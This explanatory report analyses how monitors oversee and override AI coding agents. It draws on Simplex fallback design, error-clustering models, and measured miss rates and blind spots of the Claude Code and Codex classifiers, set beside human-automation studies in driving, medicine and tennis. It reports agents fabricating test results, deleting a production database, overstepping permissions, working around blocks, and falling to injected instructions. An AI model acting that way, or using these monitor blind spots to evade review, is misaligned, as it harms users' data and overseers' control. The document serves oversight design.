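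Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Auto GCAS has more power while it acts, since it flies the whole aircraft, but it uses a tested manoeuvre, checks for failures first and returns control within seconds. A monitor with weaker evidence should have less power. For example, it could pause the agent and ask the user instead of finishing the task itself.

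The user or operator should control the monitor's off switch, not the agent. A pilot can turn Auto GCAS off because the pilot is responsible for the aircraft. But if a coding agent could turn off its monitor, the monitor would give no protection when the agent was badly mistaken or working against the user. The agent can still object, for instance by pointing out that a table is a copy, and the monitor can check whether this is true.

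### Returning control

The simplest rule, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, returns control to the agent as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover no longer holds. As with safety filters, this can lead to chattering, where control here switches rapidly between the agent and the fallback.

Suppose the car's fallback takes over 50 m from the obstacle, and the brakes respond at once instead of after the half second the monitor allowed for. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s and is 48.0 m from the obstacle. The monitor requires only 47.8 m at that speed, so it returns control. If the agent holds its speed, the car covers the spare distance in about a hundredth of a second, and the fallback has to brake again.

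A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses one condition for interrupting the agent and another for interrupting the fallback. If the car's monitor returns control only with 5 m to spare, the fallback brakes for two seconds, until the car is travelling at 10 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle. But an agent that still hasn't detected the obstacle would use up those 5 m in half a second. It would be better to wait until the cause of the takeover is gone, for example because the obstacle has moved or the agent has proposed a route around it.

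Engineers can also set a minimum time between switches, because rapid switching wears out machinery and can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable alone. In some devices, even a single abrupt switch may be harmful. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control, and proposes shifting the weight between controllers instead.

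With a coding agent, each handover also takes time, because the person taking over has to read what the agent has done and later explain to it what changed. Suppose the person costs €30 an hour more than the agent, and each error that leads to a takeover costs €60 in damage, reading and explanation. If λ such errors occur per hour, leaving the agent in control saves €30 an hour but loses €60·λ. Returning control therefore saves money only when λ is below 0.5, or fewer than one takeover every two hours. A cheaper handover would raise this limit, much as easier recovery made false alarms less harmful for the robots in RESCUE.

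### When errors come in clusters

An agent's error rate may be unusually high just after a takeover, because a mistake can leave false information in the text the agent is working from. Yan, Roze and colleagues build a model of delegation around this possibility in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026). They note that Replit's agent had fabricated data and test results before it deleted the production database, and those fabrications might have warned a supervisor.

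Their model uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. A simplified version with one kind of error is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) · Σ A · 2^(−(t − tₖ)/h), summed over all past errors k

Here μ is the normal error rate, A is how much each error raises it, tₖ is the time of error k, and h is the time the effect takes to halve. The checking effort e runs from 0 to 1, and more checking weakens the effect of past errors. In the full model, false beliefs and wrong actions are separate kinds of error, and each can lead to the other.

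Suppose the coding agent normally makes one serious error every ten hours (μ = 0.1), each error raises the error rate by 0.5 per hour, and this effect halves every hour. After three errors in quick succession, the rate is 1.6 per hour. If no more errors occur, the rate takes about 1.9 hours to fall below 0.5, the limit at which returning control becomes worthwhile. Without checking, one error leads to an average of 2.6 more, including the errors those cause in turn. If checking halves the carry-over from each error, this average falls to about 0.6, so most of the benefit of a takeover may come from preventing later errors.

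The penalty for switching also produces separate thresholds for taking and returning control. In one of Yan and colleagues' numerical solutions, the penalty is 0.20 points, and control starts to shift only if the other controller's expected result is better by more than that amount. Otherwise, whoever has control keeps it. The model sets the probability of a switch at each moment rather than its exact time, so it isn't suitable for an emergency stop.

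Yan and colleagues looked for evidence that errors cluster in real agent logs. They fitted models to records of coding agents on GitHub and tested them on 78 further sessions, which contained 52 errors. A model that used the history of errors predicted the timing and type of later ones better than a similar model that did not. The same was true of 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures, from a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals.

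This evidence is preliminary. The error labels in the coding logs are provisional, and the researchers tried other versions of the model before the final test. One error could also predict the next without causing it, because a difficult task could cause both. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, predicting trouble is different from predicting the effect of intervening, and the logs don't show that a takeover would have helped.

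All the results on delegation come from a simulation in which the researchers assumed that checking weakens the link between errors. The learned policy, which could switch between human and AI control, scored −93.6 when it started under AI control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When it started under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Without the decaying memory of past errors, the policy scored −97.2 when it started under human control, which was worse than permanent human control. The same memory did not improve two other learning methods.

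In runs that began under AI control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time when errors had half their usual effect on later errors, 46% when they had their usual effect, and 74% when they had one and a half times that effect. Doubling the penalty for handing over control reduced switching. It lowered the human share of control from 46% to 43% when the AI started, but raised it from 58% to 82.5% when a person started. A high penalty can therefore prolong a poor initial choice of who is in control.

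### What a software agent can fall back on

A fallback has to bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. A car's fallback can stop the car. For an aeroplane, which can't stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in circles, and for a spacecraft, moving to a safe orbit. Handing a task to a stronger language model, as in Zhang and colleagues' live test, may improve the average result, but it isn't a Simplex fallback unless someone has shown that the model can bring the system to such a state.

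Halting a coding agent doesn't necessarily leave its task in a safe state. Suppose the agent is moving customers' orders from `orders` to a new table. It copies the existing rows, switches the company's web servers to the new table one by one, and then deletes `orders`. The monitor's right response depends on how far the agent has got.

| Stage | Stop | Undo | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rows | Website still works with `orders` | Delete the partial copy | Possible, but not urgent |
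| Some servers switched | New orders go to two different tables | Switch back and merge the new orders | Switch the rest and merge the new orders |
| All servers switched | Safe if the copy is complete | New orders are lost unless someone copies them back | Check the copy, then delete `orders` |
| `orders` deleted | Safe if the copy is complete | Requires a backup | Nothing left to do |

Stopping is harmless before any server has switched but harmful once some have. The Simplex rule suggests that, before the first server switches, the monitor should check that a tested script can either complete the change or reverse it. If neither is possible, the monitor should block the first switch.

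Some databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The monitor can then cancel the whole group before it takes effect. Cancelling doesn't reverse actions outside the database, such as charging a customer's card. Physical actions are even harder to undo, and Qin and colleagues give dropped objects and collisions as examples. In their simulated robot trials, recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time, so a monitor could not always rely on it.

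Undoing the agent's work can also take too long. Suppose the migration starts at 4:00 and the website must be back by 6:00. An engineer needs 10 minutes to respond, and reversing the work takes as long as the agent has spent on it. If the monitor pauses the agent while it waits for the engineer, the last safe time to step in is 4:55, because 55 minutes of work, 10 of waiting and 55 of reversal add up to two hours. If the agent keeps working during the wait, the last safe time is 4:50.

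This deadline changes if the engineer can also finish the migration. If the whole job takes 80 minutes and the engineer works as fast as the agent, a takeover at any point delays completion by only the 10-minute wait, from 5:20 to 5:30. The monitor can then let the agent continue past 4:55, as long as the work done so far is correct. If it isn't, and there is no time to reverse it, the best fallback may be to make the website read-only. Customers could see their orders but not place new ones, so the business would lose sales, but the engineer would have time to repair the tables.

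## How do today's monitors of language-model agents override, and how well does it work?

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, each come with a language-model monitor. The monitor reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run and vetoes some of them, but it doesn't rewrite commands or take over the session. After a veto, the agent receives a reason and has to find another way to do the task or ask the user.

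Both companies built these monitors to replace a person who must approve each risky action. The fair comparison is therefore with that person, who also lets some harmful actions through and holds up harmless ones.

### What Claude Code's classifier sees

Claude Code's monitor is part of its auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a middle path between approving every file change and command by hand and skipping all checks. It is now the default for interactive sessions. Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order for deciding on each proposed action:

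1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow certain commands, forbid them or require a prompt. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project directory, run without review, with a few exceptions.
3. A separate model, called the classifier, reviews almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
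4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, which is usually the name of the rule that applied.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that the results can include hostile instructions from files and web pages. When the engineers included the agent's text and the results, the classifier missed more overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When they showed it only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

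Suppose the user asks for the test data to be cleared and the agent proposes to delete `orders*`. The classifier doesn't receive the list of tables that the agent retrieved, so it can't determine that `orders` exists. It may still block the command, because one of the default rules blocks the deletion of any stored resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. But the same rule might also block the correct command, since the user never named `orders_test`.

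Claude Code collects extra evidence for one kind of damage, the loss of uncommitted work. Before a command that could discard such work, it runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any. A similar check for databases, listing the tables that a pattern matches, would distinguish the harmful deletion from the harmless one.

### What happens after a block

The user can lift most blocks by describing the exact action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The approval normally covers one action. A user can also add restrictions, such as telling the agent not to push anything. The classifier looks for these in the conversation at every check, so a restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long session and drops the message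 that contained it, while a rule in the settings file isn't lost this way.

The one built-in absolute block covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier never approves this, even if the user explicitly asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute blocks. When Anthropic's servers do the reviewing and return no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, Claude Code refuses the action.

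After an ordinary block, the agent often finds a safer route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases from inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three actions, and the agent then either found a safer path or checked with the user.

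Agents don't always respond this well. As Anthropic reported in October 2026, they sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. The limit of three helps when an agent keeps attempting something the user wouldn't want, and also when the classifier is wrong. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, and a person can supply it.

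An unattended run has nobody to ask, so in the original design Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also removes the only point at which a badly mistaken agent would have had to stop.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's engineers measured both stages on an early version:

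| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for someone worried about their database, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request like "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

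Suppose 10 of every 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. The monitor with both stages blocks about eight of them along with 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. The fast filter alone blocks about nine dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore lets through one more dangerous action and avoids about 810 false blocks. This is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false block.

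In the earlier example of the orders database, the loss was 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, which favours using both stages. But that assumed a block would take some of the user's time. In auto mode, a false block usually just makes the agent retry once, so the ratio could easily pass 780 for a production database, though it rarely would for editing scripts on a laptop. A monitor could reasonably skip the second stage for commands that reach production and use it for everything else.

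False blocks do little harm, which also explains why the engineers could accept vetoes in the middle of long tasks. If every block ended the session, a false-block rate of 0.4% would stop half of all runs within about 170 actions. But at that rate, 5,000 actions produce 20 false blocks on average, enough to reach the session limit even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

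In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

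Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, from which the rest follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So a company that adds routine human approval to the classifier shouldn't expect the two error rates to multiply. The commands that the classifier misses seem to be harder for people to catch too, although the evidence for this is only six cases.

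Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who read every prompt take longer to reach the fiftieth, so those who got that far may have been the careless ones from the start.

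The testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose, so a developer about to lose a real database might read more carefully. But even if real users caught four times as much as the testers, they would catch only 54%, still far less than the classifier. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary commands the testers and the classifier rejected. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. The 0.4% from the earlier evaluation suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, but that figure is for an older version.

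### What approval rates can tell us

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence, because nearly all the commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves an even higher share.

Users reject 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of that difference must arise because users can also dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. But users see a plan only once, while they are thinking about the task, and it gives them something to disagree with. It would make sense to ask people about plans and leave single commands to the classifier. The commands still need checking because an agent can carry out a good plan badly. If the plan is "Remove the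 test tables", for example, the agent could remove every table that matches `orders*`, which could include tables that aren't test tables.

People who review a coding agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the final code won't show whether the agent read files outside the project or connected to the wrong server while writing it.

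Many users had stopped approving actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Even with a 17% miss rate, the classifier is a large improvement for these people because they would otherwise have no monitor. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that it could be worse than manual approval for someone who reads each command.

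### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, where "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

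This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. If each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%. That is almost exactly the published gap, even though the two modes would be equally safe.

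Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual review for the same kind of work. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible.

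Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier may be useful, but with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of a block. Someone would have to check what the classifier blocked to know whether the blocks were useful.

Tests with deliberate attacks are easier to interpret because the testers know which actions are harmful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the gain didn't come only from learning the examples.

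### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's monitor checks fewer actions because whatever Codex's sandbox already permits runs without review. The sandbox is an area of the computer that the operating system stops Codex from leaving. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current project. When it needs more access, it asks for permission, and a second Codex agent answers in place of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

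| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands and network requests, and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Agent's own text | Not shown | Visible messages shown, private reasoning not |
| Results of commands | Not shown | Relevant results shown |
| Three blocks in a row | User decides on the next action | Agent's turn ends |
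| Other limit | 20 blocks in a session | 10 blocks in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| User disagrees | A specific request lifts most blocks | User can approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may still refuse |

The biggest difference is in what the reviewer can see. Codex's reviewer can read the output of earlier commands and occasionally runs read-only checks. In the database example, it could find out that `orders*` matches the table of real orders, which Claude Code's classifier can't. But it reads some of the same material as the agent, so a misleading file could mislead both. Anthropic chose a monitor that knows less but is harder to influence. Neither company has published a test of the two designs on the same agent, so we don't know which catches more.

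After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent makes the approval decision because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

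Ten thousand actions from OpenAI's own use illustrate the effect. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore had three prompts, instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

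The reviewer in Codex's auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour. Comparing this with the 83% of real overeager actions that Claude Code's classifier caught means little, because the two companies used different examples. Auto-review can't catch a harmful action that the sandbox allows, so Codex can delete a file in the project folder without asking for approval, even if it is the company's only copy.

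Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode and Auto-review on the same attacks. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all with hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. No attack succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

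Most of that difference came from the agents. With the monitors turned off, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, and Codex's more restricted mode cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Codex's safeguards therefore prevented more attacks in this test, even though the Claude agents were safer overall.

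### Should a monitor replace an action instead of blocking it?

Neither product's monitor writes the corrected command itself. Claude Code lets users install scripts that change an action, but it may refuse to run an action that a script changed after the review, because the reviewer has not checked the new version.

A monitor that can identify the right action could supply it instead of leaving the agent to find it. Canale and Soulis tested this in the live part of their ReplayRCA benchmark, published in October 2026. The agents were small models doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries or handling product recalls. Before every irreversible action, another model received the run so far and the pending action, and could allow the action or replace it. It could replace only one action per run, and had to decide without being told whether the run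 was heading for failure.

The researchers then let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. They measured the monitor's effect as the difference in success rate, so luck in the continuation doesn't count in the monitor's favour. They subtracted five points for each intervention. Five models monitored the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

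| Monitor | Net gain, all runs | Gain on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 points | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 points | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 points | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 points | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 points | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

All five monitors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. Their scores differed because of when they intervened and what they substituted for the agent's action. Detecting trouble was easier here than responding to it well, which fits the finding from coding agents that improving the response to an alarm can matter more than improving detection.

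GPT-6.1 Sol corrected failures better in hindsight than live. When it saw a whole failed run and knew that it had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, among the best results of the 13 models tested. When it monitored the same 62 runs live, the success rate rose by only 30.6 points, the smallest gain among the five live monitors. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its live interventions on failing runs made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other monitors. The agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant gap, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Even so, it is a good reason not to choose a monitor by how well it explains failures afterwards.

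Apart from the five-point penalty, false alarms did almost no damage in this experiment. When a monitor interrupted a good run, it usually issued a refund or sent an email in the agent's place, and the agent still finished the task. The penalty matters more when failures are rare. If the agents failed 5% of the time instead of 71%, and the monitors' effects on each kind of run stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net gain would shrink to about 2.4 points, and that of GPT-6 Luna, which raised eight false alarms, to about 0.6.

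Replacing an action can introduce a new error, a risk that blocking doesn't carry. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models that examined the run afterwards replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of its five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest-scoring live monitor, instead changed the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five attempts, although it succeeded in three of five when its own refund went through. Blocking the refund might have left the customer waiting, but it couldn't have paid out the wrong amount.

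Canale and Soulis didn't test a monitor that could only block, so their results don't show that replacement is better than blocking. Their monitors also couldn't send the agent an explanation, while Claude Code and Codex send a reason with each block and let the agent write the new command. An agent given the reason may write the right replacement itself. It would be useful to compare replacement with explained blocking on the same runs.

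A monitor can also replace a risky action with one that only reads. Instead of deleting the tables that match `orders*`, the agent would get a list of them, including `orders`, which holds the customers' real orders. If the alarm was false, the agent has only taken one extra step. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions did less well partly because it could intervene only once per run, so it couldn't stop an agent that read the information and made the same mistake anyway. A monitor that reviews every command can still block the deletion if the agent sees `orders` on the list and proposes to delete everything anyway.

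## How do people perform and adapt when automation overrides them?

An agent may behave differently once a monitor starts to override it, and the longest record of such changes comes from people. Machines that correct drivers, doctors and tennis umpires have often prevented errors, but some people took more risks once they had the machines' help, and others started making the opposite mistake.

### Steering together or taking turns

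Driving researchers disagree about whether a driver and an automatic system should share control of a car or take turns. The debate is mostly about haptic shared control, in which the driver can feel the automation's force on the steering wheel and push against it.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the arguments from ten years of debates in front of students. Abbink favours shared control for as long as drivers have to step in when automation fails. A driver who keeps steering can feel what the automation is doing, while one who only watches may stop paying attention. Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, and all those who had let the automation drive went off the road.

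De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure just before a curve is very rare, and that shared control adds little the rest of the time. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. Automation alone is very good at keeping a car near the lane centre.

De Winter also cites an experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020). In the traded version, the program disconnected the steering wheel and swerved around a pedestrian by itself. In the shared version, the program still needed the driver's cooperation, and some drivers hit the pedestrian even though it was steering correctly. De Winter calculates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the program were right in 99% of them and steered into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. There would be 10 with the program alone, 55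 with strong steering guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The program alone would still have the fewest collisions if it were right only 75% of the time.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. A program that disconnects the wheel might also swerve when there is no emergency. If those swerves caused 45 collisions for every 1,000 real emergencies, and drivers could have avoided those collisions by resisting strong guidance, the program would have no advantage over strong guidance.

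Much of the disagreement is about how good the automation is and how much warning it can give. Petermeijer suggests traded control for simple surroundings such as motorways, where drivers can get plenty of notice, and shared control where the automation's limits are harder to predict. Automatic emergency braking suits traded control because an imminent crash is fairly easy to recognise and braking is nearly always right. Petermeijer's proposal is still a hypothesis, and few studies have compared the two designs using the same automation.

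### When the automation fails silently

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both steer throughout. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually returned once the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

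Drivers responded sooner under shared control, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less peak force and left more time before a potential collision.

Part of the difference in response time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, a response began when the driver and the automation pushed in opposite directions, so a driver who held the wheel firmly might have counted as responding. Under traded control, the driver had to take over to count as responding. The shortest time to collision is a fairer comparison. It also favoured shared control, but by only 0.35 standard deviations, and the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.03, on one of eight measures).

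The experiment also provides little evidence about complacency, because the researchers had warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed on all eight automated drives. A driver whose car has steered correctly for six months would be much less prepared. De Winter and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the better automation performs in routine use, the worse the consequences when it fails.

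### Help that encourages people to take risks

Shared control doesn't prevent over-reliance either. In the narrow-road study, people stayed slightly closer to the lane centre with shared steering, but they drove faster, averaging 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h without it. This reduced their safety margin, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and they would have needed about 15% more road to stop.

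The researchers could prevent this by making the steering help fade above a certain speed. A monitor's designers can therefore influence how people adapt to it, but they have to measure more than the error it corrects. A test that recorded only lane position would have missed the higher speeds.

Long-term effects are less certain. Studies of motor learning have found that physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder learning, so shared steering could erode driving skill. Nobody has shown whether it erodes skill more or less than traded control does.

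People can also switch the assistance off. In a survey cited by de Winter, drivers trusted commercial lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering forces were uncomfortable. But in a test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, where the automation guided the car close past a parked one, drivers preferred resisting the automation to having it switch off whenever they corrected it.

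### A block on a dangerous drug combination

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two safeguards. The ordering system blocked the combination for half of them, while a pharmacist phoned the other half to question the order, as was usual at the hospitals.

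The block was almost absolute, but HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways around it. The clinician could state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or bypass the ordering system by calling the pharmacist.

After 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the alert group, clinicians did not reorder it after 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%). At that rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 blocked orders anyway, so the block prevented roughly 85 more orders.

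However, it also delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block so obviously effective that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

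That is about one known delay for every 21 extra orders prevented. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of those orders would have led to serious bleeding, which the reordering figures don't measure. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The system could detect the combination reliably but had little information about who needed it.

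### Warnings that people can dismiss

A warning that clinicians can dismiss is less likely to delay treatment, but it may also have little effect on what they prescribe. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested warnings about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the warning, and the other saw a standard one that required no response. The table shows the results of both trials.

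| Safeguard | Drug combined with warfarin | Clinician did not reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Near-absolute block | Antibiotic | 57.2% |
| Pharmacist's call | Antibiotic | 13.5% |
| Warning requiring a response | Painkiller | 25% |
| Warning requiring no response | Painkiller | 28% |

Requiring a response made no measurable difference. The two trials involved different drugs, so the gap between 57.2% and 25% doesn't measure the advantage of a block over a warning. But direct comparisons tend to favour blocks. TechTarget reports on a review in which three of the four such studies found that blocks worked better.

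Warnings can help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing. But only 8 of the 13 randomised trials reported a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, so weaker study designs may make alerts look more effective than they are. Most of the studies didn't report patient outcomes.

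The number of warnings is part of the problem. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 alerts a month interrupted hospital staff and took up about 71 hours of their time. That is about five seconds per alert, which is rarely long enough to reconsider a prescription. The same article cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

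A hospital could therefore reserve blocks for the few combinations that are nearly always harmful, and give clinicians a quick way to get an exception. The Philadelphia block was designed to make exceptions inconvenient. That probably helped prevent careless reordering, but it may also have contributed to the delays.

### Umpires who made different mistakes

Overrides can also affect decisions that nobody overrides. Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks where the ball lands, to review umpires' calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog et al., 2024) compared umpires' original calls with and without this review. After statistical adjustment, umpires called 42.8% of balls "in" without review and 49.0% with it.

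The change was mostly on balls that landed near the lines, which umpires called in more often. They made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out.

One plausible reason is that a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and a later correction can't recreate the rest of it, while a wrong "in" call lets the players carry on. The umpire also risks embarrassment when a screen shows the whole stadium that the call was wrong, and this may be worse when the call has interrupted play.

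The calculation used earlier for blocking a deletion shows how this could shift umpires' decisions. If both mistakes are equally bad, an umpire should call a ball out whenever it is more likely out than in. If a wrong "out" call is twice as bad, the umpire should call the ball out only when the chance that it was out is above 67%. An umpire whose eyesight hasn't changed would then switch from "out" to "in" on every ball with a 50% to 67% chance of being out.

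Umpires weren't randomly assigned to matches with review, so other changes in the game could have contributed. Still, the result shows why a single error rate isn't enough to evaluate a monitor. Review can correct some of the new mistakes, but not the ones that nobody challenges.

### Letting people choose from a shorter list

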